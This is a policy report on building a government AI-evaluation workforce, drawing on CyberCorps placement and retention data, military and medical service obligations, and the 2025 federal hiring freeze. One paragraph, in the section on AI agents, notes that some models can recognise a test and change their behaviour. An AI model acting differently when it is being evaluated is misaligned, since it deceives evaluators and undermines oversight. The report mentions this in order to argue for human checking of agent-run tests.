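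The programme's mix of degrees also suits cybersecurity better than evaluation research. Only 3–4% of its graduates have doctorates. Some academics CSET interviewed wanted more places for doctoral students, but CSET was cautious because people with doctorates make up less than 2% of the federal cyber workforce and nobody had established how many more it needed. That is a sensible reason not to train hundreds more network defenders to doctoral level, but it applies less to evaluation, where some jobs require publications.

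### How many beginners can one senior supervise?

An office that hires beginners needs experienced people to teach them. NIST includes mentoring new hires and interns among the duties of its research scientist. The number that one senior can take on is roughly

juniors per senior = hours available for supervision ÷ hours each junior needs.

If a senior evaluator keeps half of a 40-hour week for their own work, and each new junior needs five hours a week of teaching, code review and help interpreting results, the senior can supervise four juniors. If an urgent evaluation leaves only five hours a week for supervision, the senior can properly supervise one. These hours are guesses, but an office that often has to report within days should probably plan for two or three juniors per senior.

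With three juniors to each senior, IFP's fully equipped centre, with about 160 technical staff, could employ 120 juniors but would need 40 seniors. CAISSI now has perhaps 19 technical posts and would need about five seniors. Universities could eventually supply most of the staff in either case, but the office would first have to find the seniors, by paying more or borrowing them.

### What AI agents change

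AI agents now write much of the code that evaluators used to write themselves, and can run tests with little help. UK AISI already requires applicants to its model transparency team to be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while checking the quality of the agents' work.

Agents may not reduce the number of evaluators that an office needs. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours of staff time, 60 for coding and running tests and 40 for deciding what to measure, interpreting the results and writing advice. Agents cut the 60 hours to 10, but staff spend 15 more hours checking what the agents did:

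10 + 15 + 40 = 65 hours.

The office saves about a third of its staff time. But if faster progress in AI makes it build tests twice as often, it needs 130 hours for every 100 it needed before. The short life of UK AISI's Zero Energy range shows why this could happen.

The kind of work changes more clearly than the amount. In this example, judgement and checking rise from 40% of staff time to about 85%. A survey by ISC2, a cybersecurity professional association, found a similar shift in that field. According to NIST's slides, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they had spent more time reviewing AI outputs over the past year.

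That is bad for beginners, who usually start with routine coding and testing. In the same ISC2 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level cybersecurity staff in the past year, and only 12% said it had increased demand, though 53% agreed that AI was creating new types of entry-level role. These figures are impressions from people in the field, not counts of jobs, and they concern cybersecurity as a whole. Still, an evaluation office that gives all its routine work to AI agents could save money now but have no experienced staff in five years. It may have to keep some simple work for trainees even when an agent could do it faster.

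Evaluators also cannot rely on agents alone to test other models. UK AISI's transparency team studies models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. An agent built on a similar model might have the same fault, so people have to read some of the raw results. A course for future evaluators should therefore teach students to find errors in an agent's work, which they will probably do better if they have first run a few evaluations by hand.

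### Teachers, computing power and access

Universities may struggle to find people to teach evaluation, because AI companies want the same experts. In March 2025 NSF brought together 18 academics and administrators to discuss AI teaching, and they said universities compete with each other and with industry for teaching staff. Brandon Ellis, an instructor at Oregon State, says many former ORTSOC students already earn more than the people who taught them.

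Sharing courses helps scarce teachers reach more students. Academics from three universities are using CyberCorps money to develop six courses that others can use, on subjects including AI alignment and the manipulation of models. George Washington University and the University of Hawaii also planned a 2026 summer institute to teach AI to cybersecurity lecturers. It would prepare them to teach an introductory course, but probably not to supervise a doctorate in evaluation.

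Computing power is another constraint. Kaza and colleagues warn that institutions with limited resources may struggle to offer practical work in adversarial testing or deep learning. Governments can provide computing power more easily than professors. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme, gives universities access to computing for teaching. In Britain, the Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with other funders, awarded research grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and can add cloud computing and advice from its experts. It funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, which overlaps with only part of evaluation.

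Funding will not give universities access to unreleased models. Students can learn most methods on models whose weights are public, and UK AISI researchers use such models for some experiments. But a test designed for a public model may be too easy for the next frontier model, and a university may not find this out until that model is released. Academics can avoid this problem by spending part of their time in a government office, which is another reason for short residencies.

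Universities are also slow to change their courses. When the NSA introduced new curriculum units in 2014, the institutions in its programme took until 2017 to all adopt them. The CyberAI team wrote its curriculum far faster, but nearly two years after it finished, only 12 institutions had validated programmes. Old Dominion's validation lasts until 2030, according to Kendall, and several generations of frontier models will probably appear before then.

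The best approach is for degrees to teach subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, machine learning and the design of experiments, and for clinics and residencies to teach the latest tools. NSF could support both without creating a new scholarship, since it now offers up to $500,000 for projects that improve AI or cybersecurity education (NSF).

### Buying evaluations from outside

Government could also leave much of the testing to outside institutions. UK AISI already works with some, including METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. But a government with few experts of its own may be unable to tell good work from bad. A minister's office that had bought the Zero Energy test from a contractor, for example, might not have known to ask about set-up errors like the one UK AISI disclosed.

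The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit outside auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that AI companies could not choose their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. According to the proposal, safety claims now rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That overlooks the work of government offices such as UK AISI, but the proposal is right that letting companies choose their outside testers is a weakness.

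Fees would give independent evaluators a steadier income and so a reason to train beginners. But because audits would be voluntary, a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless a law or its customers required one. Companies may also refuse to give an unreleased model to yet another organisation. Accreditation does not create experts, so the auditors would recruit from the same small pool as government, at least until universities trained more.

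The clearinghouse would also need people who could recognise a competent auditor, so the government would need fewer experts but still some. Outside institutions could sensibly build and run most tests, while government staff arranged access to models, handled classified work and repeated a random sample of the outside tests. An office of CAISSI's size might manage the government's share if several of its 22 people were experienced evaluators.

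## Whether people stay after their obligation ends

A CyberCorps graduate with a master's degree and a two-year obligation would not qualify for most of CAISSI's research posts until about a year after the obligation ended. The centre therefore depends on graduates staying in government after they are free to leave.

Supporters of scholarships expect many graduates to stay after their obligation ends. By then a graduate has a security clearance, colleagues and often the chance of a permanent job without going through competitive hiring, and may have come to like the work. Sceptics think the obligation only delays departure. They expect graduates who signed up for the money to leave once they owe nothing, when their clearance and experience will make them more attractive to companies than they were at graduation.

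Even if the sceptics are right that recruits leave once their obligation ends, the government gets the two years of work it paid for. But an evaluation office would lose them just as they became able to train others.

### Four meanings of staying

Figures on scholarship programmes measure several different things, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest CyberCorps figure |
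|---|---|---|
| Placement | Graduates who start a qualifying job | 95.3% |
| Completion | Graduates who serve their full obligation | No direct figure; about 3.4% of graduates have to repay |
| Time in first position | How long graduates keep the job they started in | About half of those surveyed had three years or more |
| Retention | Graduates still in government, in any job | No reliable figure |

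Someone who serves two years with the Navy and then 20 at the NSA leaves their first position sooner than someone who stays in theirs for four years and then joins a bank, but remains in government far longer. An evaluation office should care most about retention across government when it recruits from other agencies, and about time in position once people have joined it.

### Placement and completion

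The placement rate of 95.3% in NSF's latest report to Congress is the number of graduates placed by October 2025 divided by the number whose search had ended:

4,724 ÷ 4,959 = 95.3%.

The placement rate leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for work within the 18 months they are allowed. Counting them as not yet placed lowers the rate to 88.0%. Many of the 410 will find jobs, so 88% is too low a forecast. But a rate that excludes people who are still looking is slow to fall when jobs become scarce, as they did after the 2025 hiring freeze. The rate also leaves out 156 students who never graduated, of whom 123 had to repay and 33 were excused.

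NSF's breakdown by year of enrolment does not match these totals. The yearly rows add up to 4,056 placements rather than 4,724, and they show 1,389 students still at university rather than 621. The separate list of employers adds up to 4,724, so the total is probably right and the yearly rows probably come from an earlier count.

The rows for the oldest intakes should be reliable, since those graduates' job outcomes were settled long ago. The programme started badly. Of the 143 graduates who enrolled in 2001 and 2002, 23 never took a qualifying job, and the government excused 22 of them from their obligation. But NSF gives a placement rate of at least 92% for every intake from 2004 to 2019.

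Most graduates who find a job find it quickly. Among the 2,979 who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, 55% did so within three months of graduating and 82% within six. Only 3% took more than 18 months. In an earlier NSF report, covering 2012 to October 2023, the share hired within three months was 59%. Because the two periods mostly overlap, hiring in the last two years must have slowed by more than the four-point difference suggests. Neither figure includes people who had not found a job.

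Evidence on completion is indirect. As of October 2025, 170 graduates were required to repay their scholarships, or 3.4% of those whose job search had ended. This suggests that the great majority complete their service, although some graduates NSF counts as placed are still serving and could leave early.

High completion rates do little to settle the dispute, because both sides would expect them. A graduate who would owe a six-figure sum for leaving early has a strong reason to stay until the obligation ends, whether or not they want a career in government.

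### How long graduates keep their first job

NSF's 2024 surveys come closest to measuring whether graduates stay after their obligation ends. One went to graduates who had completed their obligation within the past year, and the other to those who had completed it one to eight years earlier.

| Time in first position | Completed within the past year | Completed 1–8 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 19 (10.3%) | 25 (5.7%) |
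| 1–2 years | 51 (27.7%) | 90 (20.5%) |
| 2–3 years | 73 (39.7%) | 98 (22.3%) |
| 3–4 years | 33 (17.9%) | 86 (19.5%) |
| 4–5 years | 7 (3.8%) | 75 (17.0%) |
| Over 5 years | 1 (0.5%) | 66 (15.0%) |
| Total | 184 | 440 |

The figures for recent completers differ from those NSF printed. NSF gave a total of 187, but its counts add up to 184. It also gave the last two shares as 38.0% and 5.0%, evidently misprints for 3.8% and 0.5%.

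Of the 440 survey respondents who had completed their obligation at least a year earlier, 213 reported less than three years in their first position. This does not show that about half of CyberCorps graduates leave government within three years.

NSF counts a move to a different position with the same employer as leaving the first position, unless the move is a promotion within a set career ladder, such as the automatic steps up the federal pay grades. This table therefore doesn't distinguish a graduate who changed jobs within the NSA from one who left for Google.

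Some of the 440 may also still be in their first job. Someone who has been there for two and a half years and plans to stay for ten would appear in the row for two to three years. Statisticians call such data censored, because the survey took place before the person left. The problem is worst for people who finished their obligation recently, since they have not had time to stay long.

The 2023 surveys were better on this point because they included the answer "still in the same position". Among graduates who had completed their obligation within the past year, 51.6% chose it, as did 31.3% of those one to eight years past it. These are the minimum shares of respondents who stayed in public service, since others may have moved to different government jobs. So the recent completers who replied did not leave en masse as soon as their obligation ended. NSF dropped the category from the tables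 in its next report, which makes the newer figures harder to interpret.

In the 2023 results, 49% of respondents who were one to eight years past their obligation had left their first position after two or three years, but only 3% had left after four. Many obligations end after two or three years, so people could be leaving government as soon as they are free to. Agencies could equally be promoting people at that point, and some respondents had not yet had time to stay for four years. NSF would have to publish where people went next to tell these explanations apart.

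### The people who do not answer

Surveys of former scholarship holders also miss most of them. Between 2014 and 2019 only 32% to 50% responded, as GAO reported in its 2022 audit of the programme. Even if the answers are accurate, the range of possible retention rates is very wide:

lowest possible rate = response rate × rate among those who answered

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share who did not answer.

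Suppose 40% of graduates respond to a survey, and 60% of those say they still work in government. The true share still in government could be anywhere from 24%, if all the non-respondents have left, to 84%, if they have all stayed.

The 2024 response rate may have been even lower. About 2,165 people from the 2012 to 2019 intakes had been placed, and most would have been eligible for the survey of older graduates, since scholarships and obligations each lasted two years. If so, the survey's 440 responses came from about a fifth of the group. At a 20% response rate, the same 60% would be compatible with any true rate from 12% to 92%.

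The error could go in either direction. People who left for a company have little reason to answer a government questionnaire, which would make retention look too high. But people in the intelligence agencies are also hard to track, according to GAO, and the NSA is the programme's largest employer. If they stay for long careers and don't respond, retention would look too low.

### What the auditors found and what has changed

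GAO found that the agencies running CyberCorps fully met 13 of 19 legal requirements and partly met the other six. Several of the shortfalls were in tracking people after graduation. The law required graduates to prove every year that they were still in a qualifying job, but OPM asked for proof only at the start and end of their service. OPM could have looked for graduates in government-wide hiring data, but had not because of the data's limitations. Once people had completed their obligation, there was no penalty for ignoring the government's surveys.

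NSF also had no strategy for managing the programme's risks, so GAO's auditors listed 14 themselves. One was that a top-secret clearance could take up to two years, longer than the 18 months a graduate has to start work. Two decades after the programme began, GAO could not tell whether it was meeting its goal of keeping people in public service for the long term. Crawford (2024) noted in *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent* that there was also little public research on the programme.

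The government has fixed some of this. A rule that took effect on 31 August 2023 requires graduates to document their employment and update their contact details every year while they serve (NSF 2023, Federal Register). By April 2024 GAO had closed one of its five recommendations, on setting a timetable for those yearly checks, and was still waiting for evidence on the other four. NSF has since adopted a risk strategy. A later GAO list of open recommendations to NSF contains none about CyberCorps, which suggests, but does not prove, that GAO is now satisfied with NSF's part.

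OPM has also changed its online system to record how long graduates stay in their first position. It finished the change in May 2025, too late to collect data for NSF's latest report. These records should eventually replace the less reliable survey tables, but they will still measure time in the first position, not retention in government. The new rule on yearly proof is also limited, since it applies only until the obligation ends.

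Better figures on the wider workforce may not be available soon. NSF's report refers readers to OPM's Cyber Workforce Dashboard for federal statistics, but GAO found that the dashboard was not serving its purpose for the six agencies it examined. Five of the six, including NSF, reported problems with the data.

A simpler method would be to match the names of CyberCorps graduates with federal personnel records each year. Nobody would have to fill in a questionnaire, and a move from one agency to another would count as staying. The main drawback is that central records leave out the intelligence agencies, state governments and the research centres that hire many graduates. Judging by NSF's list of employers, the match would include roughly 2,000 of the 4,724 people placed. That would still be several times as many as the survey reached, and the match would cover ordinary civilian agencies almost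 completely.

### Different obligations for the same military training

The US armed forces allow a rough comparison, because the services attach different obligations to the same training. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) examined the training of Interactive On-Net Operators, who work inside other countries' computer networks for US Cyber Command. Training and certification take one to almost three years, and officials put the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 a person.

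The Navy and Air Force required three years of service afterwards. The Army had only general rules based on the length of a course, from which GAO estimated an obligation of about 1.9 years for officers and 2.4 for enlisted soldiers. The Marine Corps had no extra obligation, so a marine who began training as early as possible had about 13 months left to serve at the end of it. Dividing the cost of training by the guaranteed service gives very different prices for a year's work:

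| Service | Guaranteed service after training | Training cost per guaranteed year |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force | 3 years | $73,000–$167,000 |
| Army, enlisted | 2.4 years (estimate) | $91,000–$207,000 |
| Army, officers | 1.9 years (estimate) | $117,000–$266,000 |
| Marine Corps | About 13 months | $203,000–$462,000 |

The Army figures are optimistic. The Army's rules on service obligations did not list a year-long course that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and career counsellors lacked the information to work out how much service each person owed. Army officials said that officers had sometimes taken the course and left soon after qualifying. These cases show that some people leave when they are not held to a service obligation, but GAO did not report how many officers did this or compare the rates at which trained operators left each service.

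It did compare how many cyber posts each service had filled. In 2021, four of the Marine Corps' six cyber career fields were below 80% of their authorised strength, while most cyber career fields in the Navy, Army and Air Force were above 80%. This fits the view that obligations help, but the Marine Corps had created its cyber field only in 2018, and its officials blamed slow clearances and the difficulty of building a new field. Posts can also be unfilled because of poor recruitment rather than departures.

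A service obligation may explain little about staffing levels on its own. Soldiers who moved into either network defence or information protection owed 36 months of service. The Army had filled about 96% of its posts in network defence but only 54% in information protection, which employs warrant officers, a rank in short supply throughout the Army. Officials also said that the obligation and the need for a top-secret clearance limited the number of applicants for both fields. An evaluation office that lengthened its service contracts could likewise attract fewer applicants.

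The military figures also show why an office should count its staff by specialism. The Army had filled 98% of its posts for cyber operations specialists, who do eight jobs for Cyber Command, but three of those jobs, which the command considered especially valuable, were critically short of people. An evaluation office could likewise fill 95% of its posts and still have nobody who can judge a biological recipe.

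The Defense Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. The Army has since carried out the one on defining obligations for enlisted soldiers, according to GAO.

### Doctors who owe service

Medicine has much better evidence, because governments have long paid for medical training in return for work in places short of doctors. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes, 34 of them American. On average, 71% of participants had completed their obligation or were still serving.

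The review's most useful finding for government employers is that participants often kept working in underserved areas after leaving the place where they first served. In six of the seven studies that compared participants with other health workers in the same kind of area, participants were less likely to remain where they had first served. But in eleven of the thirteen studies that looked at work in any underserved area, participants were more likely to be doing it. If CyberCorps graduates behave the same way, they could leave their first positions quickly and still have long careers in government.

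The difference in retention at the original site can be large. In *The comparative retention of National Health Service Corps and other rural physicians*, Pathman, Konrad and Ricketts (1992) followed rural doctors for nine years. Only 12% of doctors in the Corps, a federal programme that sends doctors to underserved areas, were still in the practice where they had started, compared with 39% of other rural doctors. Many Corps doctors had limited choice about where they went, while the others had picked their own practices. An evaluation office might therefore keep more scholarship holders if they chose to work there than if another agency assigned them.

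The timing of the commitment seems to matter too. Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (2004), in *Outcomes of states' scholarship, loan repayment, and related programs for physicians*, compared schemes run by American states. About 93% of doctors who committed at or near the end of their training, for example in return for help with their debts, completed their service, compared with about 67% of those who received scholarships and 45% of those who took student loans that service would cancel. A first-year student has to guess what work they will want years later, whereas a qualified doctor already knows the job. On this evidence, an evaluation office might do better to repay the student debts of people it has already chosen to hire than to fund scholarships. The problem is smaller for CyberCorps students than for medical students because most sign up only two or three years before they start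 work.

### Is it the contract or the person?

None of the studies in Bärnighausen and Bloom's review assigned doctors to the schemes at random. People who agree to serve in a poor rural area may already have wanted to work there. If so, comparing them with other doctors mixes the effect of the contract with the effect of that preference. Bärnighausen and Bloom concluded that, because of this selection bias, the evidence could not show that the schemes had increased the supply of health workers.

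Comparing CyberCorps graduates with classmates who took no scholarship can overstate how many people the programme adds to government. Universities select students who show a commitment to a career in security, and students who dislike the idea of government are unlikely to apply. In a hypothetical case, 60 of every 100 graduates work in government five years after their degree, compared with 20 of every 100 classmates. The difference is 40, but if 45 of the 100 graduates would have gone into government anyway, the scholarship added only 15.

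Selection can also work in the other direction, with an incentive attracting people who would otherwise be less likely to take the job. From 2000 to 2002 California offered promising new teachers $20,000 if they worked for four years in a low-performing school. Steele, Murnane and Willett (2010), in *Do financial incentives help low-performing schools attract and keep academically talented teachers?*, used the scheme's short life as a natural experiment, drawing on the careers of 27,106 people who trained as teachers before, during and after it. They estimated that, without the offer, recipients would have been less likely than similar teachers to choose such schools, and that the offer raised their chance of doing so by 28 percentage points.

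Among teachers who started in low-performing schools, 75% of scholarship recipients and 75% of non-recipients stayed in such schools for at least four years. The money brought in people who would have gone elsewhere, and they stayed about as long as the others. This is encouraging for scholarships as a way to recruit, but the obligation also lasted four years, so we can't tell from this result what happened after it ended.

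*Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) reports an experiment at New York University's law school, which used a lottery to assign students one of two aid packages of equal value. Some students took out loans that the school would repay if they went into public interest law. Others had their tuition paid at the start and owed money only if they didn't go into public interest law. Those whose tuition was paid at the start were about a third more likely to take a first job in the field. This supports the design of CyberCorps, which also pays at the start, but only as a way to get people into a first job.

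No published study of this kind exists for government cybersecurity, but NSF could run one. It would advertise an ordinary scholarship with a two-year obligation and enrol students who were willing to sign. It would then draw lots, hold half of them to the contract and release the other half, who would keep the money. Since everyone had agreed to serve, the two halves would contain the same kinds of people, and any later difference in their careers would come from the contract:

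effect of the contract = share of bound students in government − share of released students in government.

To measure selection, NSF would offer another group of students the same scholarship with no obligation from the start. Comparing them with the released students would show whether the prospect of a contract attracts more committed people or puts good candidates off:

effect of selection = share of released students in government − share of students recruited without an obligation.

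NSF would need to check on all three groups well after the obligation ends, perhaps five and eight years after graduation. Bound students are almost certain to be in government during the obligation, so an earlier comparison would only confirm that they were obeying the contract.

The study would have to be fairly large. If 30% of released students were in government after five years, detecting a rate of 40% among bound students would take about 350 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. Three groups would need about 1,050 students, or just under two and a half years of CyberCorps' intake at the 2022 to 2024 average. An evaluation office could not do this alone, because at 23 scholarship students a year, the number that IFP's fully equipped centre might fund, it would take about 30 years to fill even the two groups needed to test the contract.

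The main drawback is that released students might not work for government. If none of the 350 did, the government would lose 700 years of service, worth about $46 million at CyberCorps' historical cost of $66,000 per year of service. The actual loss would be smaller because some would serve anyway, and NSF could halve the risk by cancelling one year of the obligation instead of two.

A cheaper alternative would be to compare applicants who narrowly won a scholarship with those who narrowly missed one, using the rankings universities already make when they select students. The two groups should be very similar, and NSF would need little more than the unsuccessful applicants' names and permission to follow their careers. But the winners would also receive funding and sometimes a different education, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole scholarship, not just the obligation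 to serve.

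## Whether government has jobs for the people it trains

A service obligation is useful only if the government has a job for the graduate. In 2025, several hundred CyberCorps students and graduates were looking for government work that agencies had stopped offering.

The events of 2025 suggest that government can lack the money or permission to fill its vacancies, as well as the qualified people that supporters of scholarships usually say it lacks. According to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the Defense Department was trying to fill 28,000 cyber roles in May 2025, but a hiring freeze prevented it from giving permanent jobs to graduates of its own scholarship programme, the Cyber Service Academy.

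### How the CyberCorps pipeline failed

Demand for graduates may have been weakening before the freeze. According to NSF, student attendance at the January job fair rose from 835 in 2024 to 946 in 2025, while the number of agency booths fell from 84 to 72.

The Trump administration froze federal hiring later that January. From February, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled job offers, as Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* reported. The Defense Department's own freeze, which dates from 28 February, covered the National Security Agency, the programme's largest employer. Some students' mentors, managers who might have hired them, were also fired or took offers to leave.

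In July the programme's administrators advised students to "get creative" and look for state and local jobs, and reminded them that working for a government contractor would not count. At a job fair in September, some agencies had no openings and most of the jobs on offer did not qualify, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. A fair that students expected in October never took place.

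For graduates who miss the 18-month deadline, interest makes the debt larger than the scholarship itself. Suppose a student received $66,000 at the start of each of two years, and interest runs at 7% without compounding. By the deadline, three and a half years after the first payment, the interest would be

$66,000 × 7% × 3.5 + $66,000 × 7% × 2.5 ≈ $28,000,

which brings the debt to about $160,000. One Indiana University student told Route Fifty that she or he faced an extra $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 in undergraduate debt.

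By autumn about 250 students had organised to seek help from lawyers and Congress. NSF stopped enrolling new students that term. In November, during a government shutdown, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time to find jobs, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. An OPM spokesperson said no scholars had been sent to repayment. She presumably meant those caught by the freeze, since NSF had counted 170 graduates who had to repay over the programme's life. An organiser of the student group replied that extra time would help little while agencies were not hiring.

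In December, CISA offered 100 places, some of them internships and some jobs for graduates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Opens 100 Cyber Roles for Students Through CyberCorps Program*. NSF resumed enrolment in January 2026. But Congress then failed to fund the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, and in April CISA cancelled the summer internships. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026) reported that one official apologised to students for the "run-around" they had received "two years in a row". CISA said it was still hiring some graduates for critical posts.

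### What has happened to the graduates since

When CISA cancelled the internships, an OPM official was "confident" of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. On 2 June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, by OPM director Kupor (2026), listed 549 people in the CyberCorps talent pool as available to hire.

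The figure of 549 is higher than the 410 graduates who were looking for work in October 2025, but the two may not be comparable, because Kupor did not separate graduates from current students. Some of the 549 had probably just finished their degrees that spring. Even so, a pool of that size is hard to reconcile with OPM's forecast in April.

Agencies offered some new openings. OPM added a cybersecurity job to the US Tech Force and said it was recruiting CyberCorps participants for cyber work across government. In July the Defense Department announced summer places for 24 university cyber scholars (DoW CIO, 2026), about a quarter of the number CISA had planned to take.

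In a May email, the programme's administrators temporarily relaxed the internship rules and the quotas for where graduates work. They also warned that students enrolling now would be unemployable in two or three years without a significant background in AI. The warning alarmed current students, whose universities had mostly discouraged them from using AI, according to CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI*. OPM said the placement requirements had not changed.

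No public count appears to show how many graduates affected by the freeze have since found jobs, received a waiver or had to repay. Anyone who graduated in May 2025 reached the 18-month deadline in November 2026, so those without a qualifying job or an extension by then now owe the money. In April, five months after OPM promised the mass deferment, CyberScoop still described it as a plan.

### A shortage of people or of posts?

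Evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of general technology jobs in government. Kupor's list contained 1,829 technology candidates, including 911 whom the Tech Force had assessed for jobs at GS-14, a senior grade. He asked agencies to remove obstacles to hiring them, such as unconfirmed funding, slow security checks and a lack of staff to interview them.

A month later, Kupor said that the government "has starved for talent", according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an agency can need people it lacks the authority or money to hire. Beginners are not scarce. Graham reported in *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (2026) that the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied. But apprentices come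 to learn a trade, so the number of applicants is weak evidence of the supply of trained staff.

Evaluation offices probably lack both qualified candidates and funded jobs. Companies pay experienced evaluators two to three times as much as government does, and none of the candidate pools on Kupor's list was for people who can test frontier models. But the American testing centre has money for only about 22 staff, so it could not have hired many such people.

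### What the employers lost

More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). News outlets have widely reported that CISA lost about a third of its staff. A spending agreement in January 2026 would have let it refill some "critical" posts, but a funding lapse at its parent department soon restricted hiring again. The White House's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed cutting CISA's funding by a further $707 million.

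NIST, the testing centre's parent, shed more than 700 posts. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which works on computing standards and tests, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is a loss of nearly a quarter:

89 ÷ (289 + 89) = 23.5%.

Zhang found in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026) that NIST as a whole shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce. NIST could not make up the losses by recruiting, because people hired during 2025 made up no more than 2% of the workforce at each science agency Zhang examined.

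The AI testing centre had seemed likely to suffer much worse. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and that the cuts would gut the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The plan targeted probationary employees, who have usually been in their jobs for less than a year and are easier to fire. New offices are especially exposed to such cuts because most of their staff are recent hires.

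In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) argued that the dismissals would waste scarce expertise and make other specialists wary of government. He compared the planned cut of 497 people with the 205 who received AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison exaggerates the loss of AI expertise, since many of the 497 worked on subsidies and research for the semiconductor industry.

NIST lost more people over the year than the reported plan called for, but most left by other means. Government personnel data show no completed layoffs there under the formal procedure for cutting posts. Only about 80 of the 700 or more who left took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which kept people on full pay for several months if they agreed to leave. A court later ruled the government-wide firing of probationary staff illegal, but it did not order agencies to take many of them back.

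The testing centre survived and was advertising for a research scientist by December 2025. Neither Zhang nor CyberScoop reports how many of its AI specialists left, so it is unclear how accurate the prediction was. But a specialist considering a job there could reasonably conclude that they would face a real risk of dismissal in their first year.

### The case for a smaller workforce

The administration argues that agencies should base staffing on the work they have to do rather than on last year's headcount. In July 2026, *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) told agencies to look for duplicated functions, unnecessary layers of management and work that technology could take over. OPM also argues that recruiting once for many agencies is cheaper and faster than having each recruit separately.

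On this view, a scholarship is a poor reason to create a post. The government has already spent the tuition money and cannot get it back by paying a graduate about $85,000 a year for work nobody needs. Cuts can also make an agency decide which work matters most. Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's computing laboratory, said that having fewer resources was forcing "a very focused discussion on prioritization".

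The main weakness of this argument is that the 2025 freeze did not distinguish between necessary and unnecessary jobs. It stopped the Defense Department from hiring cyber graduates the department said it needed. Incentives to resign don't make that distinction either, and they may appeal most to people who can easily find other work.

Cuts can also slow essential work. NIST checks the encryption in products that federal agencies buy, and its 30 most recent checks took an average of 348 days. The programme had reduced its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but its manager, David Hawes, said it did so "in spite of" losing staff and that the queue would be shorter if it had kept them.

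Frazier considered another defence of the cuts, that removing cautious staff would speed up AI progress. He replied that NIST carries out policy that others set, so losing its experts would make the administration's own plans harder to achieve.

The critics are right about how the administration made the cuts, and the administration partly conceded the point in its later policy. In his July guidance, Kupor told agencies to reserve posts and money for technology staff and to aim for at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers. If agencies had planned this way before the freeze, they could have exempted many CyberCorps graduates from it.

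The longer-term harm to recruitment is harder to measure. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide whose boss championed CyberCorps, told CyberScoop he did not know how the government would regain students' trust. A former White House official told Route Fifty that professors may also hesitate to nominate students for a scholarship that could leave them in debt. The number and quality of applicants over the next few years would show whether these concerns are justified.

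### Who should bear the risk

CyberCorps places most of the financial risk of a hiring freeze on the student. An agency that withdraws an offer pays no penalty. The government loses the service it paid for, but that loss does not come out of the agency's budget.

A student's expected cost from failing to find a job is

expected cost = chance of missing the deadline × debt.

If about 95% of students are placed and the rest owe $160,000, the expected cost per student is $8,000, which is small beside the value of the scholarship. If 30% miss the deadline, the expected cost rises to $48,000. Students cannot insure against this risk, and the debt would be hardest to repay for those with the least savings, who are also the students free tuition should attract most.

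It makes more sense for government than for students to bear the risk of a hiring freeze, because only government controls hiring. Congress and the White House can change their minds between a student's enrolment and graduation, and they would have more reason to consider the consequences if they had to pay for them.

There is a good argument for leaving some risk with the student. Without a deadline, graduates could search half-heartedly for a government job until the government released them from their obligation, then join a company with a free degree. In an ordinary year, the government may struggle to tell them from graduates who searched hard but were unlucky.

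This is much easier during a hiring freeze, because nearly everyone has trouble finding work at once. Of the graduates who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, 92% did so within a year of graduating. NSF could automatically extend everybody's deadline if fewer than, say, 75% of a year's graduates had found a job within 12 months. Graduates would still have to look for work, but they wouldn't have to ask individually for more time.

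### Four ways to protect graduates

Students who spoke to CyberScoop suggested waiving the debt of people who cannot find a job, guaranteeing a job with each scholarship, or ending the programme. Government could also let graduates serve with more kinds of employer, or fund only as many students as agencies expect to hire.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost if agencies stop hiring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
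| Guaranteed post | The department that promised the job | A wider freeze may override the promise |
| Automatic release from debt | The Treasury | Government loses the service |
| Service with states, laboratories or non-profits | The employers that take the graduates | They may have few openings too |
| Intake tied to funded posts | Mostly nobody, if the forecast is right | Budgets are uncertain two or three years ahead |

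A guaranteed job is the clearest promise to students. According to *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships* (Huston, 2026), the Defense Department's SMART scholarship gives science and engineering students civilian jobs with the department after they graduate. But the same department promised jobs to its Cyber Service Academy students and then froze hiring. A guarantee is therefore reliable only if the department sets aside money for the salary and exempts the job from hiring freezes.

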